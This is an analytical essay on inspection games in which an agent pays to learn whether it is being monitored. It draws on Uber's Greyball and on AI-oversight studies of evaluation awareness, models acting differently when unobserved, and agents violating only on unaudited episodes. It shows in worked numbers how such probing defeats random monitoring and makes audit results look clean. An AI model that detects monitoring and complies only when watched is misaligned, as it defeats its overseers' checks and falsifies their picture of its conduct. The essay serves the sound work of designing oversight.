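# Agents that pay to find out whether they are being monitored

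## Random monitoring and what the agent is assumed to see

Random monitoring means checking only some of the occasions on which a person, firm or machine could break a rule, chosen at random. Tax authorities, ticket inspectors and arms-control agencies rely on it because checking everything costs too much. The party bound by the rule (the agent) has to decide whether to comply without knowing whether the party that enforces it (the overseer) is watching, so fear of the penalty keeps the agent compliant even when nobody is. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is being watched. If it can find out, it can break the rule whenever the overseer isn't watching.

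The ride-hailing company Uber did this in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014, four months before a pilot programme made its service legal there. City enforcement officers were requesting rides through the app, and Uber used a software tool called Greyball to look for signs that a request came from an official. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber could use the tool to ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies, and from accounts with credit cards that it believed belonged to government workers. The city found that Uber had blocked 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had refused 29 requests from enforcement officers. The city's report, quoted in The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017), dated the evasion to 5–19 December. Uber said the program turned away users who were violating its terms of service,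 according to the City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news*.

Each ride request was one occasion, and the city was monitoring it if the customer was an officer. Greyball's check was a probe, which is an action taken to learn whether monitoring is present or how it works. The one blocked account that did not belong to an official looks like a false alarm, meaning a probe result of "monitored" when nobody is monitoring. According to the *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), the terms Portland later set for its 2015 pilot prohibited companies from blocking city officials from their apps.

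### The basic inspection game

Game theorists call the underlying situation an inspection game. In the simplest version, the two sides choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. The agent gets zero if it complies. If it violates, it gets a gain g when the overseer is not monitoring and suffers a penalty L when the overseer is. The overseer loses c each time it monitors and suffers a harm h from any violation it fails to monitor. The harm h is larger than c, since otherwise the overseer would never monitor. For now, monitoring always catches the violation and prevents the harm. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff and then the overseer's.

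| | Overseer monitors | Overseer does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| **Agent violates** | −L, −c | g, −h |

Write p for the monitoring rate, the probability that the overseer monitors a given occasion. An agent that violates without probing first (a blind violation) can expect

(1 − p)g − pL.

Complying pays zero, so blind violation stops being worthwhile once this expression falls to zero, which happens when

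p ≥ g / (g + L).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. At a monitoring rate of 5%, blind violation has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 per occasion, so the agent violates. At 10% the expected value is zero, and at 20% it is −10.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Part of the argument's appeal is that harsher penalties can replace frequent monitoring, which saves money. Raising the penalty from 90 to 990 lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%. Unreliable monitoring raises the threshold. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013)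 includes a probability λ that an inspection catches the violator, and the threshold becomes g / (λ(g + L)). If inspections catch only half of violations, the 10% threshold rises to 20%.

So far p has been given. If the overseer instead chooses it freely on each occasion, no definite pair of actions is stable. If the overseer never monitors, the agent violates, but if the agent is sure to violate, the overseer wants to monitor. If the overseer is sure to monitor, the agent complies, and then monitoring wastes money, so the overseer stops. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The overseer monitors with probability g/(g + L), and the agent violates with probability c/h. If monitoring costs c = 2 and an unmonitored violation does harm h = 40, the agent violates 5% of the time indefinitely.

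The violation rate in this equilibrium, c/h, does not depend on the penalty L, so a harsher penalty only lets the overseer monitor less. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to George Tsebelis. It does not hold in their own version, where the inspector keeps the fine, so a bigger fine makes inspecting more attractive and lowers the violation rate.

An overseer that can commit to a monitoring rate in advance does much better. It sets p slightly above 10%, the agent always complies, and the overseer's average cost is about 0.2 per occasion, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a version of this for an inspector who spreads a limited number of visits over many periods. If the inspector commits to the same randomised schedule he would have used without commitment, the inspectee acts legally as long as any visits remain. The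 commitment is hard to keep because each check of a compliant agent looks like a waste.

### What the agent sees

The threshold g/(g + L) depends on p being the probability the agent faces when it decides. This is an assumption about what the agent perceives, and it varies between models.

At one end, the agent observes neither the monitoring rate nor whether the overseer is monitoring this occasion, and has to work out the rate from what a sensible overseer would do. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator this way. The regulator checks whether AI companies have really removed people's deleted data from their trained models, and neither side observes the other's move, as in the unannounced inspections that European data-protection authorities carry out. The paper proves that it is more cost-effective for the regulator to announce its inspection intensity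 in advance. An announced intensity can change the company's behaviour, but a hidden one cannot, so a regulator that hides it balances only fine revenue against inspection costs.

In that result, the regulator discloses its monitoring policy, the general rule for when and how much to monitor. An agent that knows the policy may still not know whether it is being monitored today. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) bases its whole model on this assumption. A benefits agency or lender publishes the probability with which it will audit each type of claim, and applicants see those probabilities before deciding whether to lie. Publishing them doesn't change the deterrence calculation. One of the paper's examples is Virginia's rule that a toll evader owes the unpaid toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, g is 5 and L is 100, so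 catching a little under 5% of evaders is enough to deter evasion, even if drivers know the figure.

The case where the agent sees past inspections is more awkward, because they can reveal whether it is being inspected now. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the inspector makes one visit in two days, the inspectee plans a single violation, and the payoffs are again 10 and 90, with the inspector losing whatever the inspectee gains. After the first day, the inspectee knows whether the inspector will come on the second. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/11, about 9%. This is slightly below the 10% for the one-shot game, because a first-day visit lets the inspectee violate safely on the second.

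At the other end, the agent knows for certain whether the overseer is monitoring this occasion. Random monitoring then deters nothing on the unmonitored occasions. At a 10% rate, the agent complies when monitored and violates the rest of the time, for an average payoff of 9. A higher rate only reduces the share of occasions on which it is free to violate. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, say that testing an AI system is worthless if the system knows whether it is in a test or in real use. The overseer also underestimates the violation rate if it relies on the monitored occasions. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, simulated an agent that received the audit signal outright, with audits on 20% of episodes. The agent attempted the violation in 79.2% of the 500 episodes, while the estimate computed from the audited episodes was 0.0%.

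In all of these cases the modeller decides what the agent sees, but a model can also let the agent decide. Before acting, the agent can pay a probing cost k (in effort, time, money or risk) for a report on whether the overseer is monitoring. It then has three options instead of the basic game's two: comply, violate blind, or probe first and then choose. The report may be wrong, either through a false alarm like the one in Portland or through a miss, where the probe reports "clear" on a monitored occasion. If the probe is accurate enough and k is low enough, violation can be worthwhile at a monitoring rate that would deter a blind agent. Uber's costs included building the tool and losing the fare of any genuine customer it turned away.

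Probing for information is different from already having it. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested, however it came to recognise this. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares documented incidents of AI misbehaviour, cites two examples of models responding to such information. Mythos 5 was more candid when told that it was unobserved, and a Gemini model raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning trace in 12 of 20 runs. Neither example requires a probe, because the first model was told and the wording of a task can be enough to make a model suspicious. The difference matters to an overseer because a probe is an action, which the overseer can make more expensive or record and hold against the agent. It can't do either with a suspicion that came from the task itself.

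### What recent models of AI auditing assume

In most recent game models of AI oversight, what the agent sees ranges from nothing to a free signal. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides whether to check the answer. In their toy example, the solver acts only on a noisy estimate of its chance of being right. The audit rate that leaves the solver indifferent is its benefit from misbehaving divided by the gap between its rewards for good and bad behaviour. Because the solver keeps that benefit even when the auditor catches it, the gap corresponds to g + L, which gives the familiar threshold. The auditor decides only after the solver has answered, so the solver cannot discover the decision in advance. It could at most learn the auditor's habits, and it does that only through training. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent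 is similarly blind because it and the human choose simultaneously.

Chen and colleagues treat the agent's ignorance as something the overseer can create. The AI knows how many tests there are and what passing them leads to, but its memory is wiped between tasks, so it cannot tell whether it is being tested or used for real. The overseer has no penalties. Suppose a misaligned AI would get 10 from the bad action in real use and −1 from the good one, and the overseer deploys it only if it behaves well on a single test. The AI has to behave well with the same probability in both situations, and with these payoffs its best choice is about 45%. Hiding which task is the test therefore exposes the misaligned AI more than half the time and makes it behave better in real use if it passes.

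The paper also extends the model to cover the risk that an AI might "find ways to obtain information" about which task it is facing. The AI now observes noisy signals about where it is, and the overseer can still screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly by running enough tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the AI receives the signals automatically and does not choose how much effort to put into looking for them.

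*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models what agents know in more detail, but it also gives them no way to pay for better information. An agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and an "information capability", which is a fixed rule for generating a private signal about the state of the world. The agent reports to the overseer, gets a reply, receives its signal and acts. More capable agents get better signals and can pretend to be less capable.

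Beliefs about enforcement can be just as fixed. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 incident in which AI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent weighs the prospects of an attack against a perceived hazard that stays constant. The paper acknowledges that agents that watched their peers attack for days without consequence would have lowered their estimate of the hazard.

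Zhu and colleagues come closest to modelling an agent that tries to find out whether it is being monitored. They observe that work on random auditing of AI usually assumes, without saying so, that the audited system cannot observe the draw. They also report a related conclusion from Gans and Holden (2026), that randomised oversight deters a utility-maximising agent only if the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts. Zhu and colleagues' own measure of leakage takes the worst case over everything the agent might do, including actions it takes to get more information. But looking costs their agent nothing, and they deliberately assume nothing about its motives. Their model therefore has no k to compare with g and L, and cannot be used to predict when an agent would look.

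## Theory: what a paid look does to compliance at a fixed monitoring rate

Published economic models of enforcement don't quite include an agent that can pay k to learn whether the overseer is monitoring, so the thresholds and worked numbers below are original calculations. They use the earlier payoffs: a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and zero for complying. They assume that the overseer keeps the monitoring rate p fixed whatever the agent does, that the agent knows p, and that nobody punishes the agent for looking.

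Start with a probe that never errs. The table gives the expected payoffs of the agent's three options.

| Option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Comply | 0 |
| Violate blind | (1 − p)g − pL |
| Probe, then violate only if clear | (1 − p)g − k |

An agent that probes pays k every time, even when it learns that the overseer is monitoring and gains nothing, but it never incurs the penalty. It therefore prefers probing to violating without probing whenever k is less than pL, the expected penalty that probing avoids.

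For the agent to comply on every occasion, neither way of violating can be worth more than zero. Blind violation gives the familiar condition. For probing, (1 − p)g must be no larger than k, which rearranges to a minimum for p. Full compliance therefore requires both

p ≥ g / (g + L) and p ≥ 1 − k/g.

With k = 2, blind violation stops being worthwhile at a monitoring rate of 10%, but probing remains worthwhile until the rate reaches 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The overseer has to monitor eight times as often to get the same compliance. If each check costs 2, as before, the overseer's average cost per occasion rises from 0.2 to 1.6.

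Looks do not reduce compliance if they are expensive enough. The two thresholds are equal when the cost of a look, k, is gL/(g + L), which is 9 here. If a look costs 9 or more, the agent never has a reason to buy one. Below a 10% monitoring rate it does at least as well by violating without looking, and above 10% it does at least as well by complying.

The table shows what the agent does at various monitoring rates when a look costs 2. The last two columns give the share of all occasions, and the share of monitored occasions, on which it violates.

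| p | Blind violation | Probing | Agent's choice | Violations, all occasions | Violations, monitored occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 7.9 | Violate blind | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5.0 | 7.5 | Probe | 95% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 7.0 | Probe | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | −20 | 5.0 | Probe | 70% | 0% |
| 60% | −50 | 2.0 | Probe | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | −70 | 0 | Comply | 0% | 0% |

(At exactly 80% the agent is indifferent, and the table assumes that it complies.)

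The last column is as misleading as the audit-based estimate in the *Blindfold* simulation. At a 30% monitoring rate, the agent violates on 70% of occasions, yet every monitored occasion looks clean. An overseer that made 300 random checks and found nothing would ordinarily conclude, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below 1%. That conclusion wrongly assumes that the agent behaves the same way on the occasions the overseer didn't pick, though the arithmetic is correct and the selection is random. More checks of the same kind would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong number. It would need evidence that doesn't come from the checks, such as total losses.

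### Why heavier penalties stop helping

In the basic game, raising the penalty from 90 to 990 cuts the required monitoring rate from 10% to 1%, which is Becker's case for combining rare checks with heavy penalties. This no longer works once the agent can pay 2 to look, because the required rate is then 80% at either penalty. The penalty L doesn't appear in the formula for that rate, 1 − k/g, because an agent with a perfect probe never incurs it. A penalty of 2.5 is already as useful as any larger one, since it is enough to make violating without looking unprofitable at 80% monitoring.

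Making checks so rare that looking for them isn't worthwhile doesn't secure compliance either. To deter blind violation, the expected penalty pL has to be at least as large as the expected gain, (1 − p)g. At any monitoring rate below 80%, this gain is more than 2, so an expected penalty big enough to deter a blind agent is also bigger than the price of a look, and the agent buys the look instead of complying.

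A higher penalty can even make compliance look perfect while barely reducing violations. In the 1% row of the table, the agent violates blind and the overseer finds a violation every time it checks. If the penalty rises to 990, blind violation is worth nothing and probing is still worth 7.9, so the agent starts to probe. It then violates only when it isn't monitored, so every check comes back clean, but the true violation rate has only fallen from 100% to 99%.

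The gain from violating matters more when the agent can pay to look. In the basic game, the overseer can offset a tenfold gain with a tenfold penalty and keep the monitoring rate the same. Against an agent that looks, compliance depends on the ratio of the price of a look, k, to the gain, g. If the gain is 100 and a look still costs 2, full compliance requires monitoring on 98% of occasions. If the gain is 2 or less, the agent never looks. A low price for looking therefore does the most damage when the stakes are highest.

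Reusing a probe lowers k in the same way. A tool that costs 200 to build and is used on 1,000 occasions costs 0.2 per occasion, and with a gain of 10 the required monitoring rate is again 98%. Uber's Greyball was closer to a reused tool than to a new investigation of every customer.

### When the probe makes mistakes

Real probes produce both misses and false alarms. Write m for the probability of a miss on a monitored occasion, and f for the probability of a false alarm on an unmonitored one. An agent that violates only after a "clear" report can expect

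(1 − p)(1 − f)g − pmL − k.

The formula again includes the penalty, multiplied by m. At a 30% monitoring rate with no false alarms, a miss rate of 0.1 gives 7 − 2.7 − 2 = 2.3, so probing is still worthwhile. A miss rate of 0.2 gives 7 − 5.4 − 2 = −0.4, so the agent complies.

We can also see this from what the agent should believe after a "clear" report. Before looking, it puts the chance that the overseer is monitoring at 30%, well above the 10% at which a blind agent stops violating. With a miss rate of 0.1, a "clear" report lowers that chance to about 4%, and violating becomes attractive. With a miss rate of 0.2, the report lowers it to about 8%. That is still under 10%, so an agent that got the report for free would violate. But the report is worth only 1.6 per occasion on average, less than the 2 that the look costs.

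Solving for p gives the rate that stops this kind of probing:

p ≥ ((1 − f)g − k) / ((1 − f)g + mL).

The next table applies the formula with k = 2 and no false alarms. Every entry is higher than the monitoring rate needed to deter blind violation, which is 10% for the smaller penalty and 1% for the larger.

| Miss rate | Required monitoring, L = 90 | Required monitoring, L = 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
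| 0.01 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 4% |

So penalties deter again when the probe sometimes misses monitoring, and even a small miss rate can be enough if the penalty is very large. The overseer can again make Becker's trade of less monitoring for larger penalties, but the penalties have to rise a lot. To get the required monitoring rate back down to 10% against a probe that misses one monitored occasion in ten, the overseer needs a penalty of 700. If the probe misses one in a hundred, the overseer needs 7,000. Many overseers can't impose penalties that large, because the agent doesn't have that much to lose.

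False alarms discourage probing even without a penalty, because they make the agent pass up safe violations. With f = 0.5 and no misses, the agent can violate on only half of the unmonitored occasions, and the required rate falls from 80% to 60%. With f = 0.8, the agent never gains by looking.

Misses also put a few violations into the overseer's sample. The agent violates at rate m when monitored and at rate 1 − f when not. At 30% monitoring with m = 0.1 and f = 0, the overseer finds violations in 10% of its checks, while the agent violates on 73% of all occasions. To estimate the overall rate from its checks, the overseer would need to know how accurate the agent's probe is.

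### How this differs from hiding a violation

Economists and lawyers have worked for decades on a closely related problem, in which offenders spend money to make detection less likely. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) gives the general principle that a penalty discourages violations but also encourages those who still commit them to put more into hiding them. A violator faces a "menu" of detection probabilities, each with its own price. In the three-option game, this menu has two entries, a detection probability of p for free and a detection probability of pm at a cost of k.

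Sanchirico doesn't conclude that penalties stop working. Someone who has already chosen the best level of avoidance gains nothing from a small change to it, so a slightly higher penalty raises their expected penalty by the increase multiplied by the remaining probability of detection. The same holds for probing. At a 30% monitoring rate, adding 10 to the penalty raises the expected penalty per occasion by 3 for a blind violator, by 0.3 for an agent whose probe misses monitoring one time in ten, and by nothing for an agent with a perfect probe. Sanchirico's argument and the 80% result are therefore compatible, and they differ in how much risk the agent still runs after it has paid.

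Most of the avoidance Sanchirico describes is concealment, such as shredding documents, lying to investigators or never creating a record. The railway company Union Pacific, for example, discouraged its claims investigators from documenting evidence extensively. Someone who conceals a violation has still committed it on the occasion the overseer checks, so a better check might find it. An agent that probes has complied on that occasion, so a better check would find no violation.

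A comparison with *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) shows that this matters a good deal for policy. Heyes models a firm that may accidentally discharge a pollutant. The firm can spend money on preventing discharges or on making its plant hard to inspect. Heyes's examples of the latter include building redundant clean areas for inspectors to visit and buying land around the plant to keep remote sensors further away. The firm minimises the total of both kinds of spending plus its expected fines.

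Heyes proves that more thorough inspections always raise the firm's effort at prevention, assuming that money spent on concealment achieves less against a more thorough inspector. More frequent inspections and higher fines may raise that effort or lower it. They give the firm a reason to prevent discharges but also a reason to hide them, and once discharges are harder to find, the firm gains less by preventing them. Effort rises only if each extra unit of spending on concealment cuts the chance of detection by a smaller percentage than the unit before it. Heyes therefore recommends more thorough and possibly less frequent inspections.

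This advice should be reversed for an agent that looks first. Checking more thoroughly is useless if the agent already complies whenever it is checked, while checking more often at least reduces the number of occasions on which it can safely violate. An overseer that gets clean results therefore needs to know whether the agent is hiding violations or finding out when it will be checked. The overseer should look harder at the occasions it already checks in the first case, and check more occasions or make the probe less informative in the second.

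Heyes also explains why a crackdown may seem to work and then fade. A firm can raise its prevention effort at once, but it replaces its plant slowly. When inspections become more frequent, it can at first respond only by taking more care. Over the following years it switches to equipment that is harder to inspect and drops the extra care. An agent that needs time to build a probe would presumably behave similarly, complying until the probe is ready and then resuming its violations.

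### Avoidance and the case for maximum fines

Other work studies how large the fine should be. Becker's trade implies that it should be as large as possible. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that this need not hold when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of detection. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) explains that this is because a higher fine makes offenders spend more on avoidance, which is a cost to society.

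Malik objects to very high fines because they cause waste. In the three-option game, they fail because the agent doesn't pay them. There is waste here too, since at a 30% monitoring rate the agent spends 2 on every occasion just to learn whether it can violate. Malik also finds that avoidance costs give the state a reason to screen offenders when some offences are worth allowing. In Sanchirico's extreme case, a court that could see an offender's gain exceeded the harm would impose no penalty, so that offender would have no reason to hide. This argument doesn't apply to an overseer that wants compliance on every occasion.

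Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, restores the case for maximum fines, provided that offenders' avoidance efforts respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. Checking less often then makes offenders less careful, which can outweigh the effect of the bigger fine. This cannot happen in the three-option game because, as explained above, an expected penalty large enough to deter is also large enough to make paying for a look worthwhile. In Langlais's model, harsher policies can also lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. Only the fall in arrests carries over to the three-option game, where a heavier penalty can make every check come back clean while the agent violates almost as often as before. An authority that counts arrests would mistake the decline for better compliance.

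*Deterrence and avoidance* (2009) also shows that raising punishment or enforcement may increase crime. In the simplest version of the probing game, a higher penalty can't increase violations, because at worst it moves the agent from always violating to violating only when it isn't monitored. But it can increase them if the agent buys one probe and uses it for several kinds of violation. Suppose an agent faces two opportunities, one worth 100 and one worth 8, and the overseer monitors each with probability 10%. A perfect probe costs 20 and covers both.

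At a penalty of 90, the agent violates on the large opportunity without buying the probe, which is worth 90 − 9 = 81 to it, and complies on the small one. Buying the probe would be worth only 0.9 × 108 − 20 = 77.2. Doubling the penalty to 180 reduces the value of violating without the probe to 72, so the agent buys it. The agent then also uses the probe on the small opportunity, where the old penalty was enough to make it comply. Its overall violation rate rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of the overseer's checks that find a violation falls from half to zero.

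In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, a regulator chooses between surprise and announced inspections, and the firm chooses how much to spend on avoiding detection. The best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, but it may be lower when the regulator announces them. An accurate probe turns a surprise inspection into an announced one, except that the agent has paid for the notice. The regulator could then no longer use surprise to justify a high fine.

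### Learning the rule, the rate or the occasion

Another group of papers also concerns information and its cost, but these papers deal with what people know about sanctions, whereas a paid look reveals whether the agent is being monitored.

Louis Kaplow's 1990 article *Optimal Deterrence, Uninformed Individuals, and Acquiring Information about Whether Acts Are Subject to Sanctions* is about people who don't know whether the law punishes a given act. In *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) list this kind of ignorance among the reasons why less than maximal sanctions may be desirable. Learning the rule usually helps the overseer, because the rule is the same whether or not anybody is checking, and a person who learns that it covers an act has a reason to avoid the act everywhere. Kaplow (1992) makes a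 related argument in *Rules Versus Standards*, that conduct is more likely to reflect rules set out in advance than standards defined only after people act. By contrast, an agent that learns where the monitoring is has a reason to comply only there.

Bebchuk and Kaplow model people who know the rule but misjudge the probability of getting caught. Half overestimate it, half underestimate it, and nobody can pay for a better estimate. Suppose an act does harm of 10, and the state wants the expected sanction to match. It could impose a sanction of 500 with probability 2%, or a sanction of 100 with probability 10%. If people misjudge the probability by one percentage point in either direction, they perceive an expected sanction of 5 or 15 under the first policy, and 9 or 11 under the second. The first policy therefore leaves some people badly underdeterred and others badly overdeterred, so the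 state may do better with lower sanctions and more enforcement.

This is a second argument against rare checks and heavy penalties, independent of the one about probing. Bebchuk and Kaplow's difficulty would disappear if the state could make everyone believe the true rate, but the agent in the three-option game already knows the true rate and still violates, because it has paid to learn whether the particular occasion is monitored.

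### Whether real agents calculate like this

One objection is that hardly anyone works out expected values before breaking a rule. Stevenson (2004) argues in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence* that most people seem not to know the exact boundaries of rules or the sanctions for breaking them, and that this is an enormous problem for the classic model of deterrence. Bebchuk and Kaplow cite survey evidence that people's estimates of enforcement probabilities vary widely.

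This is a good objection to the 10% threshold, because a blind violator has to know whether p is 9% or 11%, and probably doesn't. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about probing, because an agent that can look only has to notice that the look costs little compared with what it stands to gain. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and a look that costs 2, the agent pays to look whether it believes p is 3% or 75%. At a 30% rate, it does so whether it believes the penalty is 10 or 10,000.

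Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives in roughly the right direction. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* used traffic data from experiments in the United States and Israel, and found that red-light running fell sharply when either the fine or the probability of getting caught went up. Drivers who could always tell whether a junction was monitored would have had no reason to care about the fine, so at face value the result suggests that many couldn't tell. But violations would also have fallen at any monitored junction if drivers had started checking for monitoring before running the light, so the interpretation depends on where the violations were counted.

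The laboratory subjects in *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) bought information qualitatively as theory predicts, even where the prediction was counterintuitive. When one answer was more likely than the other at the outset, the promise of free information later led them to buy more information beforehand. The experiment did not involve monitoring, and compliance decisions made without clear criteria outside a laboratory may well be less orderly.

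Agents can also misjudge how accurate their probes are. An agent might believe its probe is perfect when it misses one in five monitored occasions. At a 30% monitoring rate, this agent expects to gain 5 per occasion but actually loses 0.4. It still violates on 76% of occasions, at least until it learns from the penalties. Misses restore deterrence only if the agent knows about them, so an overseer that has secretly degraded a probe will catch more violations before it prevents any.

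The model's least realistic assumption is probably that complying and violating differ only in money and risk. Many people would feel bad about breaking a rule even if they were certain to get away with it. The model can include this discomfort by subtracting it from the gain. If the discomfort is equivalent to 5, the net gain is 5 and the required monitoring rate falls from 80% to 60%. If it is equivalent to 8, the agent never buys a look. A population will contain agents of both kinds, and the scrupulous ones don't make the overseer's checks more informative about the rest. If one agent in ten looks before violating and the other nine always comply, then at a 30% monitoring rate violations occur on 7% of all occasions but never on monitored ones.

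## Theory: how the overseer should respond to an agent that can look

An overseer that knows the agent can look should change its monitoring rate, in a direction that depends on the purpose of monitoring. If the overseer wants to catch violators, it ends up monitoring less than it would against an agent that can't look, but if it wants to prevent harm, it ends up monitoring much more.

The equilibria and worked numbers below are original calculations. They use the earlier gain of 10, penalty of 90 and perfect probe that costs 2, and assume that each check costs the overseer c = 2. Each time, the overseer decides whether to monitor, and the agent complies, violates without probing, or pays for a probe that reveals the overseer's decision. The results hold when a probe costs less than 9, because the agent never buys one above that.

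### An overseer that wants catches

Suppose the overseer earns b = 10 for each violator it catches and loses nothing from the violations it misses. A police unit judged only on its arrests is roughly in this position. If the agent can't look, the overseer monitors 10% of the time and the agent violates with probability c/b, or 20%.

That arrangement no longer holds once the agent can buy a look for 2, because at a 10% monitoring rate probing is worth 7 and complying is worth nothing. But the agent can't always probe either. If it did, the overseer would never catch it and would stop checking, and the agent would then have no reason to buy looks. In equilibrium the agent therefore mixes probing with blind violation, which requires both sides to be indifferent between their options.

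- The agent is indifferent when (1 − p)g − pL = (1 − p)g − k, which gives p = k/L, or about 2.2%. Both options are then worth about 7.8, so the agent has no wish to comply.
- The overseer is indifferent when a check earns what it costs. It earns b only if the agent violates blind, so the agent must do that with probability c/b = 20%. It probes the other 80% of the time.

The agent now complies only when it probes and finds the overseer monitoring, which happens about 1.8% of the time (0.8 × 2.2%). Monitoring has fallen from 10% to about 2%, and compliance from 80% to about 2%.

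The overseer couldn't detect any of this from its hit rate. One check in five finds a violation whether or not the agent can look, because that is the rate at which the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking. A heavier penalty reduces both monitoring and compliance. If L rises from 90 to 990, the monitoring rate drops to 0.2%.

### An overseer that wants to prevent harm

In the basic game, the overseer loses h = 40 from each violation it fails to monitor. Without probing, it monitors 10% of occasions and the agent violates on 5%.

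When the agent can probe, the overseer can't settle at a low monitoring rate. At 2.2%, for instance, the agent would violate on every unmonitored occasion, so the overseer would rather lose 2 by checking than 40 by not checking. The rate therefore rises until the agent is willing to comply.

- The agent is indifferent between probing and complying at the fixed-rate threshold, p = 1 − k/g, or 80%. Blind violation loses money at that rate, so the agent never tries it.
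- The overseer is indifferent when the cost of a check, c, equals the harm it expects from not checking. That harm is h times the probability that the agent probes, so the agent probes with probability c/h = 5% and otherwise complies without looking.

A probe comes back clear one time in five, so violations occur on only 1% of occasions, compared with 5% in the basic game. The agent's ability to look reduces violations only because the overseer now monitors eight times as often. The agent is no better off on average, because the expected gain from a probe equals its cost.

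This works even if the check only records the violation, so that the harm still occurs and the overseer earns 10 for the catch. The equilibrium is the same as long as the overseer also cares about the harm, because an agent that sees the monitoring doesn't commit the violation. Compliance therefore collapses in the catches-only case because the overseer doesn't care about violations it never sees.

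### What commitment is still worth

The overseer that wants to prevent harm has the same expected total cost in both equilibria, because in each it is indifferent between its mixture and monitoring every time, which costs c. The table gives the expected costs per occasion, first without commitment and then for an overseer that can fix its monitoring rate in advance and keep to it.

| | Monitoring | Harm | Total |
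|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, agent can't look | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| No commitment, agent can look | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Commitment, agent can't look | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Commitment, agent can look | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

If the agent can't look, commitment cuts the overseer's cost from c to 0.1c, a saving of 1.8. If the agent can look at a cost of 2, commitment cuts the overseer's cost only to 0.8c, a saving of 0.4, so the option to look removes more than three-quarters of the value of commitment. A committed overseer couldn't do better by monitoring less than 80% of the time, because the agent would then look, and every unmonitored occasion would cost the overseer 40.

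In general, commitment saves the overseer cL/(g + L) against an agent that can't look and ck/g against one that can. The second saving is proportional to k, the price of a look. At a price of 0.2, it is only 0.04 per occasion, so the overseer loses little by monitoring everything.

The promise also becomes harder to keep as the promised rate of checking rises, because the overseer can save more by quietly stopping. At least until the agent finds out, stopping can save 0.2 per occasion if the overseer has promised to check 10% of occasions, and 1.6 if it has promised 80%.

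Commitment doesn't help if the overseer has the wrong goal. An overseer that cares only about catching violations would commit to checking just under 2.2% of the time, so that the agent would never look and would violate every time. Almost every check would then catch a violation.

### Seeing the rate and seeing the draw

The value of commitment in the table comes from promising a rate while keeping each draw secret. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, study the general case, in which one player commits to a mixed strategy (a set of probabilities) and the other replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome. They show that the committed player does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

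The overseer therefore wants the agent to see the monitoring policy but not the draw from it. A perfect probe reveals the draw. Alon, Emek and colleagues point out that earlier work on players who respond to each other's strategies had not considered leaks of the realised draw from a mixed strategy.

The opposite problem arises if the agent has to pay to see the rate. Suppose the overseer sets its rate in private, and the agent can pay 0.1 to see the rate but can't look at individual draws. If the agent is sure that the rate is just over 10%, it won't pay to confirm it, so the overseer can cut the rate to zero unnoticed. The agent can work this out too, so it doesn't trust that the rate is just over 10%, and the two sides are back in the basic game's mixed equilibrium, where the overseer pays 2 instead of 0.2.

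In this game, the overseer can't give the agent a reason to look by varying the monitoring rate. It would sometimes have to set the rate below 10%, which it would do only if few agents looked and those that didn't look rarely violated. Under those conditions it would never set the rate above 10%, so the average would be below 10%. Every agent that didn't look would then violate, which contradicts the condition that they rarely do.

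Showing the agent the monitoring rate for free works much better than charging a small fee for it. If the agent learns the true rate on even one occasion in 200, through a leak or a published audit, the overseer's promise to monitor 10% of the time can hold. Cutting the rate to zero would save the overseer 0.2 per occasion, but on one occasion in 200 the agent would see that the rate is zero and do harm of 40, an average loss of 0.2 that cancels the saving. This strengthens the case for Lin and colleagues' advice that a regulator should announce its inspection intensity, provided the announcement is verifiable.

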